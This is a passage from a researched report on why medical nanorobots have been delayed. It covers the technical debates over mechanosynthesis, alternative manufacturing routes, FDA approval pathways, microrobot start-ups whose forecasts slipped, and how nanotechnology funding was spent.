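Present methods are far slower than the rate in the first row of the table because the operator takes a new picture after every approach. Even with ten million of its planned assembly lines, the Nanofactory Collaboration would need about 300 tips on each line, working at the fastest rate in the table, to produce one dose a year.

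No workshop could make billions of tips one by one, so tips would have to make other tips. A single fabricator can't build anything large, so *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes a factory of many small ones that should be able to duplicate itself. Suppose an assembler has a million atoms, as Drexler once imagined, and places one atom a second. It would copy itself in 12 days. After 52 doublings, or about 20 months, there would be 4,500 trillion assemblers, more than enough for the first row of the table. To control them, Drexler and Merkle proposed broadcasting instructions from a single source to trillions of assemblers. Ray Kurzweil's *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* points out that switching off the source would also stop the copying.

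Doubling would make the throughput problem much easier, but it can start only once the first assembler works, and that assembler has to be very accurate. If it places atoms in pairs, a copy takes half a million placements. To have a 50% chance of making a flawless copy, it could make only one error in about 700,000 placements. For a respirocyte, the limit is one in 13 billion. Designers could relax these limits by building small parts, inspecting them and discarding the bad ones. A part that takes 1,000 placements would come out right half the time with one error in about 1,400, but that error rate is still about a hundred times lower than the rate for the carbon placements achieved so far.

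The Nanofactory Collaboration's list of unsolved technical problems is longest for mechanosynthesis. The list probably understates the difficulty of assembly and mass production, where there have been fewer experiments to reveal problems. Freitas and Merkle's proposal for the full development programme dates from 2008, but they released it only in 2025, as they note in *Nanofactory Roadmap*.

### Smalley's fingers

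Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a football-shaped carbon molecule, thought the approach was impossible. In his Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and replied, "The simple answer is never."

Smalley had two main objections to robots that build materials atom by atom. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. The atoms around a bond move during a reaction, so a robot would need to hold all of them as well as the two that are joining, and its fingers, which are also made of atoms, would not all fit in the space. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem. The atom being moved would bond to the finger that held it and might not come off in the right place. Smalley also calculated that a robot making a billion bonds a second would need 19 million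 years to make 6 × 10²³ of them, enough for a few grams of material.

Drexler and Smalley exchanged open letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the "fingers" Smalley objected to. Ribosomes (which make the cell's proteins) and enzymes already build molecules precisely by bringing reactive groups together in the right position. Drexler proposed machines that would do the same with stiff mechanical arms.

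Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison to enzymes but argued that enzymes work in water, and that the chemistry they can do there doesn't extend to materials such as crystalline silicon. He also argued that without an enzyme's intricate control of the surrounding atoms, pushing two molecules together would seldom produce the intended reaction. Drexler answered that positioning reactive molecules in a vacuum would remove the need for a solvent. By the end they were hardly discussing chemistry, and Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of runaway robots.

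The Ottawa experiments are the best evidence so far on this dispute, and they mostly favour Drexler. At the moment of reaction, the chip moves along a single line towards a single molecule. The silicon crystal on one side and the stiff cage on the other hold the neighbouring atoms in place, without any fingers. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for people interested in preserving bodies by freezing, concludes that in these limited systems the two finger problems are "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". That conclusion seems fair, although the article's readers hope for molecular repair.

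But Smalley was right that the bonds would compete. The first tool gave the wrong product nearly half the time on bare silicon. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strength of carbon's bond to the tool at 5.20 electronvolts and its bond to silicon at 5.14. Bond strength alone would therefore favor the carbon staying on the tool, but in most attempts it stayed on the silicon. Freitas and Merkle had designed their diamond tools entirely by calculation, so they should probably expect a few similar surprises. Smalley's "never" referred to a general-purpose assembler, which would need many more reactions than the handful now available.

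### Heat, stickiness and water

Richard Jones, a British physicist who studies soft materials, raised different objections in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. He accepted Drexler's argument from the molecular machines in cells, but held that those machines work because they are soft and use the conditions around them. Drexler and Freitas, he argued, wanted to shrink stiff, factory-style engineering into an environment that doesn't suit it.

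Thermal motion makes every part of a small machine shake. For a part held in place with stiffness k, the typical distance it moves is

x = √(k_BT/k)

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres, less than a tenth of an atom's width. If the stiffness is only 0.1 newtons per metre, the arm shakes by 0.2 nanometres and could easily hit the wrong atom. This is why Drexler chose diamond. His answer works on paper, but it depends on the whole arm, including every joint, being as stiff as the calculation assumes. The Ottawa team avoided most of the problem by working at very low temperatures.

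A gear could also seize against its housing, because two flat diamond faces a third of a nanometre apart attract each other with a pressure of several thousand atmospheres. Drexler tried to design parts so that the attraction is nearly equal at every angle and cancels out as the part turns. Jones also doubted that small pieces of diamond would keep their shape, since atoms at a surface tend to rearrange, and in a small piece most of the atoms are near a surface. Blue and colleagues saw something similar in silicon, where neighbouring atoms sometimes formed new pairs after the tool had removed one, but the researchers could still identify the new arrangements and build on them.

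Water is probably the hardest of the three for a medical machine. The reactive tools work only in a vacuum, and a finished nanorobot would have to keep its moving parts clean while exchanging molecules with blood. Biostasis reasonably argues that a product need not operate in the conditions it was made in, since computer chips are made in vacuum chambers and work in offices. But a chip can be sealed in a case, while the respirocyte's pumps have to open onto the blood to work.

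Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied that several of Jones's points were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones had compared a nanorobot in the body to a rubber clock in a clothes dryer. Freitas and Merkle answered that inertia and gravity govern the clock, while viscosity and adhesion govern the nanorobot. This is correct, but adhesion was one of the problems Jones had raised. They also rejected the charge that 15 years of intense research had produced little, saying that diamondoid machinery had received "zero years" of it. Eighteen years later, neither side's claims can be tested on a diamondoid gear because nobody has made one.

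### DNA that folds itself

Engineers have had more success with methods that make many devices at once and don't try to control every atom. None of these methods supplies everything a nanorobot needs.

| Route | Typical size | Output | Rough cost | What it can't yet supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA origami | 50 to 100 nanometres | Hundreds of billions in a small tube | $200 a milligram, perhaps falling to 20 cents | Its own power, propulsion or a reusable computer |
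| Chip lithography | 50 to 300 micrometres | Up to a million on a wafer | About a cent each | A computer that fits in a cell-sized device |
| Laser 3D printing | 5 to 100 micrometres | Usually one at a time, in seconds to minutes | Mostly time on an expensive printer | Electronics and onboard decisions |
| Modified living cells | 1 to 20 micrometres | The cells multiply | Cheap for bacteria; hundreds of thousands of dollars per patient for immune cells | Parts made to an exact design |

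DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology introduced in 2006, comes closest to the intended scale. A chemist mixes a strand of virus DNA about 7,000 bases long with some 200 short strands, each of which matches two or more separate stretches of the long one. As the mixture cools, the short strands bind to those stretches and pull the long strand into a planned shape. Random thermal motion, which would disturb a diamond arm, assembles this shape by moving the strands around until matching stretches meet and bind.

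A tenth of a millilitre can yield about 600 billion copies of a DNA device in one run. As many of these devices as there are respirocytes in a dose would weigh about 0.04 milligrams and cost less than $10 at laboratory prices. In 2017 Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich showed how to grow the DNA strands using bacteria and their viruses, and projected a cost of around 20 cents a milligram. But each device has only about half a million atoms.

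The folding is good but imperfect. Rothemund found that roughly 70 to 90% of his better designs folded properly. In 2018 another Munich group, led by Ralf Jungmann, found that a given short strand was present in 95% of structures if it belonged near the middle of the shape, but in only 48% if it belonged at the edge. A gearbox probably couldn't work with a few strands missing, although a container can.

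In 2012 Shawn Douglas, Ido Bachelet and George Church at Harvard made a hinged DNA barrel, about 35 by 35 by 45 nanometres, with antibody fragments inside. Two DNA locks held it shut, and it opened only when both bound the right protein on a cell. It worked on cells in a dish. In 2018 researchers in Beijing and Arizona rolled a 60-by-90-nanometre DNA sheet into a tube around thrombin, a protein that clots blood. The tube opened when its fasteners bound a protein on the walls of tumour blood vessels, and the thrombin then blocked the vessels. Treated mice with melanoma survived for a median of 45 days, compared with about 20 for untreated mice, and the tumours disappeared in three of eight treated mice.

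In 2024 Björn Högberg's group at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm hid six cell-killing molecules inside a DNA structure that exposes them in acidic conditions, such as those around a tumour. The device reduced tumour growth in mice by up to 70%. Like the earlier devices, it has no motor and drifts until it meets its trigger. It senses and acts, but only through a single built-in response. Freitas's respirocyte, by contrast, would have to load and unload gases thousands of times a day.

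DNA can form moving parts too. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich built a DNA arm that swings on a flat base. External electric fields drive it, much as magnets drive most microrobots.

### Making microrobots in batches

Chipmakers solved their own throughput problem decades ago with lithography. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, then etch or add material where the pattern allows. Each step shapes every device on the wafer at once, so making a million takes little longer than making one. In 2020 Marc Miskin and colleagues at Cornell University used lithography to make walking robots less than a tenth of a millimetre long, fitting about a million on a four-inch wafer. The more capable Pennsylvania–Michigan robots, which carry a computer, cost about a cent each.

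The method works best on flat layers. Its finest features are around ten nanometres wide, far too coarse for a pump with pockets that fit single molecules. Simpler devices can be much smaller. In 2009 Ambarish Ghosh and Peer Fischer at Harvard grew glass corkscrews about two micrometres long by letting vapour settle on a tilted, turning wafer. One wafer can hold billions of them. The pair then added a magnetic layer and used an external magnetic field to make the corkscrews swim. Manufacturers can therefore choose between huge numbers of cell-sized devices with no electronics and smaller numbers of much larger robots that can run a program.

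Laser printing can make a wider range of shapes. The printer focuses a laser inside a liquid resin that hardens only where the light is intense enough for molecules to absorb two photons at once. Moving the focus draws a solid object with details of 100 to 200 nanometres. In 2024 a team at the California Institute of Technology used the technique to print hollow spheres about 30 micrometres across, and tested them against bladder tumours in mice. The technique's drawback, like that of mechanosynthesis, is slow production. A printer that takes ten seconds per device makes 8,640 a day and would need over 300 years to make a billion. Splitting the laser into many beams speeds up printing, and making the devices larger can reduce the number a patient needs to a few.

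### Borrowing a machine that copies itself

Living cells already do what Drexler wanted from an assembler. Some gut bacteria can double every 20 minutes in good conditions, so after about 14 hours one bacterium could have as many descendants as there are respirocytes in a dose. Together, the bacteria would weigh roughly five grams, and their main raw material would be sugar.

Engineers can modify such cells or attach things to them. In 2016 Sylvain Martel's group, which had earlier steered a bead through a pig's artery, used bacteria that follow magnetic fields and seek out low oxygen. The bacteria supplied the motor, the fuel and the oxygen sensor, and the group attached about 70 drug containers to each one. After injection beside tumours in mice, up to 55% of the bacteria reached the oxygen-poor regions, where drugs carried by the blood penetrate poorly.

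CAR-T therapy, which doctors already use against some blood cancers, relies on engineered immune cells. Technicians take a patient's T cells and add a gene for a receptor that recognises the cancer. The cells then find their targets, kill them and multiply in the body. In function they are the closest thing in routine use to the nanorobots forecasters promised, although nobody designed most of their parts. The first such treatment cost $475,000 when it went on sale in the United States in 2017, partly because technicians had to prepare each patient's cells separately.

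Some researchers build new bodies out of cells. In 2021 a team from Tufts University, the University of Vermont and Harvard reported clusters of frog cells that swim and sweep loose cells into piles, some of which grow into new swimming clusters. The process stopped after a few generations and needed a dish already stocked with frog cells.

Bioengineers who work with living cells are limited by the cells' chemistry. They can give a T cell a new receptor, but no cell can store oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres or receive a new program through a pulse of sound, as the respirocyte was supposed to do. Living cells can also mutate, and a patient's immune system may attack cells from someone else.

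## Clinical trials, approval and company finance

A microrobot that works in pigs, as the Zurich capsule does, still has two development stages ahead of it, human trials and routine use. In the United States, a company needs the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) consent to test a new drug or a risky device in people, and its approval to sell the product afterwards.

### Drug or device

The FDA reviews drugs and devices in separate centres under different rules, and many microrobots combine the two. The lead centre for these combination products depends on the "primary mode of action", meaning the part that does most to treat the patient. The device centre led on drug-releasing stents because the treatment depends mainly on the metal tube holding the artery open. The drug centre would probably lead on the Zurich capsule, because its clot-dissolving protein treats the patient, while device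 reviewers checked the magnets and software. A company that is unsure which centre will lead can request a ruling, and the FDA has 60 days to reply.

Sayad, Ur Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Nanorobotic Approaches Against Multidrug-Resistant Infections*, write that the lack of a clear category for active devices is probably the biggest obstacle to clinical use. That seems too strong, because Congress wrote rules for combination products in 1990 and the FDA approved the first drug-releasing stent in 2003. The FDA has also granted designations to two products from Bionaut Labs, a Los Angeles company that makes magnetically driven microrobots for the brain, according to the company's news page, *Updates*. One product, which combines the robot with doxorubicin to treat brain tumours, was designated an orphan drug. The other, for Dandy-Walker syndrome, a rare childhood disorder in which fluid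 builds up in the brain, was designated a humanitarian device.

The larger problem is the lack of agreed tests. Before a first human trial, a drug company usually has to study toxicity in two animal species, one of them not a rodent. If a microrobot dissolves, its maker must also show what it turns into, how quickly, and where the remains go. The Zurich capsule's gelatine melts, for example, but its iron oxide and tantalum stay behind. If doctors are supposed to remove the robot, the company must show that they can do so reliably, and what happens to the patient when they can't. Sayad and colleagues find that researchers still lack full toxicity profiles covering long-term distribution in the body, chronic effects and effects on reproduction.

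The robots that patients receive must also match the ones that passed the tests. A laboratory can publish results from the best robots in a batch, but a manufacturer is responsible for every robot and has to produce sterile, uniform batches and trace each one. Sayad and colleagues report that many new fabrication methods fall short of this standard. *Translational Application of Biomedical Microrobots in Female Reproductive System* (Yurtsever and Pumera, 2026) adds that laser printing is slow and expensive and has few body-safe inks.

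Once a company has this evidence, it applies to start a trial. The trial can begin if the FDA raises no objection within 30 days and an ethics board agrees. Companies that want to sell abroad may also have to satisfy other authorities. *Embodied Cross-Domain Intelligence in Biomedical Microrobots*, a 2026 review, notes that the regulatory route and the risk class differ between the United States and the European Union, and that robots making their own decisions will also raise the question of who is responsible for them.

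### How long trials take and how many products survive

Drugs usually go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 100 people, phase 2 up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 several hundred to several thousand. The US biotechnology trade association BIO and two data companies tracked drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and published the figures below.

| Step | Main question | Average time | Share that go on |
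|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to help patients? | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it beat a placebo or the usual treatment? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 years | 91% |
| Whole path | | 10.5 years | 8% |

Of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 52 reach phase 2, 15 reach phase 3 and 8 are approved. A drug-carrying robot that entered phase 1 in January 2027 and moved at the average pace would reach the market in the middle of 2037. In 2005 Freitas forecast that doctors would be using nanorobots at most five years after the first one worked, which is less than half the average time for human trials and review alone. A robot that carries a familiar drug might do better than average, because the FDA can accept existing data on the drug.

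Devices have no numbered phases. A company often begins with a feasibility study of ten or so patients and then runs one larger "pivotal" study. How much evidence it needs depends on the route:

- **510(k) clearance** is for a device much like one already on sale, and often requires no human trial. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days.
- **De Novo classification** is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk. The target is 150 days.
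- **Premarket approval** is for the riskiest devices and normally requires a pivotal trial. The target is 180 days, or 320 if the FDA consults an outside panel.

These targets exclude the time a company spends answering questions. In a 2010 survey of more than 200 device companies, Josh Makower and colleagues found that 510(k) clearance took an average of 31 months from first contact with the FDA, and premarket approval took 54 months. Industry groups supported the survey, and its figures are old, but even premarket approval took less than half as long as the drug path. There are no comparable success rates for devices, partly because so many reach the market without a trial. A company with a microrobot therefore has good reason to hope that the device centre will lead its review.

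### Start-ups waiting for a first patient

In April 2022 Bionaut planned its first human trials "in just two years", according to The Star's *California start-up sends tiny robots on voyage into brains*. The robots are a few millimetres long and contain a small, strong magnet. Later that year the company raised $43.2 million. BioscienceLA's *Team behind Apple's Face ID develops tiny robots to deliver drugs* says the money was to fund those trials, starting with a brain tumour.

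In February 2024 Bionaut raised more money for the same purpose. Garfinkle (2024), in *Bionaut Labs raises an extension round in preparation for micro-robot clinical trials*, put the total at over $70 million and reported that human trials would begin "later this year". Dandy-Walker syndrome had become the first target because it was a comparatively simple case. An analyst at PitchBook, which tracks private companies, told her that fundraising was nice, but the real test was putting the robot into a person without toxic effects. No report of a first patient has appeared since, and Bionaut's own list of updates mentioned no trial as of November 2025.

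Bionaut lists only its orphan drug and humanitarian device designations from the FDA, and neither permits a trial. Some readers may have thought it was further along because Kahn (2025), in *Startup pioneering tiny robots that can travel inside the brain*, wrote that the FDA had given it "clearance to test its robots". An orphan drug treats a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. Its maker gets tax credits, and seven years of exclusive sales if the FDA approves it. A humanitarian device is for a condition that affects no more than 8,000 people a year. Its maker can sell it after showing that it is safe and probably helps, without the usual proof that it works.

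The humanitarian exemption can still save many years. TheraSphere, a treatment made of radioactive glass beads 20 to 30 micrometres wide, went on sale for liver cancer under the exemption in 1999 and received full approval only in 2021. The beads are larger than a red blood cell and stay in the liver permanently, so neither their size nor their permanence rules out approval. They have no motor, and doctors release them into the artery that feeds the tumour.

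Robeauté, a Paris company founded in 2017, is developing a robot 1.8 millimetres long that pushes through brain tissue to collect tumour samples. Surgeons plan its route on brain scans, and unlike an ordinary biopsy needle, it can follow a curve. A fine wire trails behind it to carry data and instruments, so it isn't strictly a microrobot. It carries no drug in its first use, which should make it a device under FDA rules.

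Robeauté spent its first five years and €1.4 million finding out whether its technology was feasible, according to Startups Magazine's *The stuff of sci-fi*. Since 2022 it has worked on validation and regulation, and in January 2025 it raised another €27.2 million. It hoped to start human trials in 2026 and, according to Fox News' *Rice-sized robot could make brain surgery safer and less invasive*, to sell the robot internationally by 2030. Tests on sheep had gone well, with no major bleeding. *Robot-assisted biopsy a bibliometric analysis of global trends, hotspots, and emerging frontiers*, published in August 2026, describes what appears to be the same robot and still classes the work as preclinical. No report of a human trial had appeared by early December. If the company misses its 2026 date, getting from a feasible machine to a first patient will have taken more than four years, and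 the trials themselves will then take the times given above.

Endiatx, a Californian company founded in 2019, has gone further with PillBot, a robot the size of a small multivitamin capsule that patients swallow. Its parts cost $35 and include a camera, a battery and three pumps that squirt water to move it around a full stomach. A doctor, possibly in another city, steers it with a game controller and watches live video for about half an hour.

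In 2024 Endiatx expected to finish its trials that year, obtain FDA clearance in 2025 and start selling in the United States in early 2026, according to The Robot Report. The trials were still running when Kahn wrote about them in January 2025. Later that year The Robot Report's *Swallowable robot offers real-time, non-invasive stomach diagnostics* stated that the trials had shown the device to be safe and effective, and repeated the dates for clearance and launch. No report of either has appeared. The chief executive, Torrey Smith, had earlier allowed for a much longer wait. In January 2023 he said a 15-year licensing agreement with the Mayo Clinic should give the company enough time to get PillBot through a trial and onto the market, according to MedTech Innovator (2023).

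| Company | Forecast | Late 2026 | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bionaut, 2022 | Human trial by about April 2024 | None reported | Over 2½ years |
| Bionaut, 2024 | Human trial in 2024 | None reported | Nearly 2 years |
| Robeauté, 2025 | Human trial in 2026 | None reported | None until the year ends |
| Endiatx, 2024 | FDA clearance in 2025 | None reported | Nearly 1 year |
| Endiatx, 2024 | US launch in early 2026 | None reported | About 8 months |

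These delays are short compared with those for nanorobots, but the forecasts looked only one or two years ahead and came from people who already had a working device. Bionaut's second forecast was for a date at most eleven months away, which the company has now missed by about 23 months.

The companies are also small for what they are trying to do. Aylin Sertkaya and colleagues estimated in 2022 that developing a complex therapeutic device costs $54 million on average, or $522 million after counting failed projects and the cost of capital. Bionaut has raised more than $54 million, but only a small fraction of $522 million. Endiatx raised $7 million in 2024, according to VCPost's *PillBots* (2024), and the Mayo Clinic paid no cash for its stake. Venture capital funds usually return money to their investors after about ten years, and the average drug takes at least that long to get from phase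 1 to approval.

Companies may also start with small markets. Robeauté's first targets include tumours in children's brainstems and tumours that need repeated biopsies. The CORDIS page for the company's European Union grant, *Smart brain biopsies with self-propelled microrobot for in vivo 3D navigation*, values these niches at €0.3 billion, compared with €3.67 billion for all biopsies of this kind.

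### BIND Therapeutics

BIND Therapeutics failed even though it got its product into patients. Robert Langer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Omid Farokhzad of Harvard Medical School founded the company in 2006 to make nanoparticle drugs that targeted tumours. Its main product, BIND-014, carried the chemotherapy drug docetaxel in polymer particles about 100 nanometres wide. Molecules on the particles' surface bound to PSMA, a protein on prostate cancer cells and on the blood vessels of many other tumours.

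The first patient received BIND-014 in January 2011, and in 2013 its developer, BIND, raised about $70 million by selling shares to the public. In April 2016 the company reported disappointing phase 2 results in cervical and head-and-neck cancers, and cut more than a third of its staff. A lender then demanded early repayment of a loan of about $15 million. BIND filed for bankruptcy in May, and Pfizer bought most of its remaining assets for $40 million in July.

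Seven in ten drugs that enter phase 2 fail there, so the result was ordinary. It also fits the animal evidence that Wilhelm and colleagues published the same year, in which targeting molecules helped only modestly. A large drug company can absorb such a failure, but BIND depended on one main product and had debts. The drug failed because it didn't help enough in trials, not because regulators stopped it.

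### Which robots have reached people

Scientific reviews and press reports seem to disagree about whether medical micro- and nanorobots have entered human trials. *The Application of Micro/Nanorobots in Cancer Therapy*, a review from May 2026, states that use in human subjects "has yet to be initiated". Sayad and colleagues report the same for infections, and Yurtsever and Pumera report it for the female reproductive system. But Kahn gives PillBot, which was then in human trials, as an example of "micro and even nanoscale robots".

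Both accounts are right about the machines they describe. *Use of Micro/Nanorobots In Vivo for the Eradication of Bacterial Biofilm* defines a medical micro/nanorobot as a structure between about 300 nanometres and 300 micrometres wide that turns a source of power into movement. Robeauté's robot is six times as long as that definition allows, and a two-centimetre vitamin capsule is more than sixty times as long.

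| Device | Size | How it moves | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoparticle drugs | 10 to 200 nanometres | Drift in the blood | Routine use |
| TheraSphere beads | 20 to 30 micrometres | Drift in the blood | Routine use |
| Micro/nanorobots as the reviews define them | 0.3 to 300 micrometres | Magnets, sound, light or chemical fuel | Animal tests |
| Zurich capsule | 1.69 millimetres | Magnets and the bloodstream | Animal tests |
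| Robeauté's robot | 1.8 millimetres | Onboard motor, with a wire | Animal tests |
| Bionaut's robot | A few millimetres | Magnets | Animal tests |
| PillBot | Vitamin capsule | Water jets | Human trials |
| NaviCam capsule | About 27 millimetres | Magnets | Routine use |

The last row is a camera capsule that doctors steer through the stomach with an external magnet. The FDA authorised it in 2020, and *Review of Gastrointestinal Capsule Robots* (August 2026) lists it among products on sale. An untethered, magnetically driven robot is therefore in routine medical use, though its length is 27,000 times the width of a respirocyte.

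Everything in the table that has reached people either drifts or travels through the gut. Swallowed devices avoid most of the requirements that are hard for microrobots to meet, because they never enter the blood and the body expels them unaided. *Human gastric magnet-controlled capsule endoscopy conducted in a standing position* describes an early trial in 31 healthy volunteers. Operators steered the capsule to every target, and all 31 capsules left the body within 72 hours. The first camera pills, which couldn't be steered, moved through development and approval even faster. *Endoscope Capsules* dates the first live pictures from a pig's stomach to 1996 and FDA approval to 2001, five years later.

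Loose use of the word "nanorobot" adds to the confusion. *Advancements and challenges of nanorobots in surgical medicine* (Guo, Lan and Liu, 2026) applies it to devices from the nanoscale to the microscale, including those that move passively. Another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Integration With Nanotechnology for Cancer Therapy*, advises caution with the term because most of these devices are not fully autonomous. A loose enough definition would include Doxil, which has been on sale since 1995.

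### Why the 2020 vaccines were so fast

The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 show how quickly regulators can move. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March, and two large trials began in late July. The FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, eleven months after the sequence was published. Both vaccines went through all three phases of trials, but the companies overlapped the phases, and the FDA examined data as they arrived.

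Much of the work behind the Covid-19 vaccines was already done. Researchers had studied the same kind of viral protein in earlier coronaviruses, and regulators had approved patisiran, a drug delivered in lipid nanoparticles, in 2018. Governments also removed most of the financial risk. The US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine worked, and it paid for much of the development of Moderna's, so the companies could build up production before they had results.

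The pandemic shortened the vaccine trials because infections were so common. Pfizer's final analysis needed only 170 cases of COVID-19 among about 43,000 people, and these accumulated in under four months. There were 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 95%. With a tenth as much infection, the same trial would have taken roughly ten times as long. Emergency authorisation also has a lower legal standard than full approval, although the FDA still asked for about two months of safety follow-up on at least half the volunteers. Pfizer's vaccine received full approval in August 2021.

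Bionaut's first trial would have few of these advantages. Dandy-Walker syndrome affects about one in 30,000 babies, or around 120 a year in the United States. Even if every family agreed, a trial of 30 newborns would need a quarter of the country's cases for a year.

Clot-dissolving robots have better prospects, though Atkinson reported in November 2026 that they were still in animal tests. Strokes are common, a scan shows within minutes whether the vessel is open, and doctors usually judge recovery after 90 days. A pivotal trial could therefore be fairly quick once a company can make the robots consistently and has evidence that they are safe. But doctors can already dissolve many clots with drugs or pull them out through a catheter, so the FDA has little reason to accept weaker evidence than usual, and no government has placed a large advance order for microrobots.

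## Which obstacle caused the delay

There are four common explanations for the delay in medical nanorobots. The machines may have been much harder to build than their designers claimed. Governments and investors may never have paid for a serious attempt. Easier technologies, such as nanoparticles, antibodies and catheters, may have met the demand. Or regulators may have been too slow. The lesson for other forecasts depends on which explanation is right.

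### Slow approval

FDA approval can't have directly delayed diamondoid nanorobots, because no finished device is waiting for approval and none has reached a human trial. Approval was the last step in the plan Freitas gave Nanotech.biz, and researchers are still working on the first. Diamondoid gears would also be useful in factories and computers, which need no FDA approval. If regulators had caused the delay, similar machines would already be at work there, but nobody has made the gears for those uses either.

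Regulation could still have an indirect effect, because investors account for it when deciding what to fund. Suppose a drug-carrying robot would be worth $1 billion on the day it went on sale. With the average drug's 8% chance of success and 10.5 years of trials and review, an investor who wants a return of 10% a year should value it at about $29 million on the day trials begin ($1 billion × 0.08 ÷ 1.1^10.5), minus the cost of the trials. If the robot would cost more than that to develop, the investor will put the money elsewhere and the robot will not reach a regulator.

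The same arithmetic shows why approval probably wasn't what deterred investors from the respirocyte. In the example, trials and review divide the robot's value by 34. An investor in 2005 who expected to wait 20 years for a working respirocyte, with a one-in-twenty chance of getting it, would have divided its value by about 135 before considering trials. Those odds are only an illustration, but real investors seem to have been even less patient. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones, the physicist who had criticised Drexler's stiff designs, said that even the most long-term investors generally want a return within five years. Nanomachines couldn't have offered that even if they had needed no approval.

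The prospect of trials did not stop investors from backing nanoparticle drugs either. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), the FDA's annual spending on nanotechnology has risen from just under $8 million to more than $11 million, as more medical products come in for review.

Approval costs matter more for microrobots, because working devices exist and small companies have to pay for the trials. A regulator can also delay a finished product. Chinese authorities approved the NaviCam stomach capsule in 2013, seven years before the FDA authorised it, although the company may have applied later in the United States. But microrobots for the bloodstream haven't reached routine use in China or anywhere else, so the FDA's caution can't be the whole explanation.

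### Where the nanotechnology money went

Drexler argued in *Radical Abundance* (2013) that materials scientists and chemists had taken over the word "nanotechnology" and the public money raised in its name. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who was writing a nanomechanical engineering textbook with Freitas in 2005, went further in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He argued that central funding did harm because it gave established scientists who wanted the money a reason to discredit a rival idea.

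If a lack of funding caused the delay, we would expect the public budget to contain almost nothing for molecular machines, officials to have passed over reasonable proposals, and progress to have been quick wherever someone did fund the work.

The budget fits their account. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative began in 2001 and covers research on matter about 1 to 100 nanometres in size. It has no single fund, so each agency decides what to spend and the government adds up the totals. The National Science and Technology Council puts the sum since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including $1.45 billion requested for 2026. In 2024 the agencies spent $2.25 billion. The National Institutes of Health spent $765 million of this, about three-quarters of it on applications, devices and systems.

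The council lists 28 examples of projects at small companies that agencies supported in 2023. They include fat particles that release an overdose treatment slowly, anti-fog coatings for spacesuit helmets and a way of controlling invasive ants. None is a machine for building with single atoms. These examples are only a selection from hundreds of awards, but Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker considering whether to support work on the risks of atomically precise manufacturing, looked at the whole field in *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015). It found no focused effort to develop the technology, although the initiative's budget exceeded $1.5 billion that year. Its analyst, Nick Beckstead, had worked with Drexler at Oxford, which could have influenced his judgement, but Jones had also conceded that funding bodies had not supported an openly Drexlerian programme.

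It is harder to establish whether officials passed over a reasonable proposal. The Foresight Institute's *Atomically precise manufacturing as the future of nanotechnology* accuses several leading scientists of distancing themselves from Drexler's goal around the time the initiative began. It says that to do so, they pointed to old descriptions of assemblers and "grey goo", a scenario in which self-copying machines consume the Earth's resources.

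Congress then ordered a review of the initiative, which the National Research Council published in 2006 as *A Matter of Size*. Four of its pages covered manufacturing by site-specific chemistry, which is close to what Drexler had proposed. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. But it concluded that the error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments to find out. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, saying it had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed work, though it gave the subject only two pages.

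In *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), Drexler said there was pressure first to prevent the American study and then to make it negative, and that the recommendation to fund experiments disappeared from the executive summary. This is one interested party's account. The committee's verdict was neutral, so any pressure at least partly failed, although the recommendation did have little effect.

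Drexler's allies also struggled to say what they wanted. In 2007 the Foresight Institute, Sun Microsystems and the research organisation Battelle, among others, sponsored a roadmap. Drexler told Beckstead that it had little visible impact, perhaps because its recommendations were diffuse, its sponsors didn't promote it strongly and influential people hadn't taken part. Official hostility later eased enough for the US Department of Energy to host a workshop on the subject, where Drexler gave the keynote address (Drexler 2015, *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*).

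The Nanofactory Collaboration's plan assumed at most $5 million a year, less than the initiative's agencies spent in an average day in 2024. The government could have afforded to fund a project that was unlikely to succeed, so technical doubts alone don't explain why it didn't, and Drexler and Hall have a good case on this point.

### What happened when someone paid

Some people did try to develop the technology. Zyvex, a Texas company, was founded in 1997 to build an assembler. Freitas worked there from 2000 to 2004, by his own account, and the company later sold carbon nanotube additives that strengthen materials. In 2008 a British research council awarded Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham about $3 million to test Freitas and Merkle's diamond tools, but his group did not go on to build a diamond structure.

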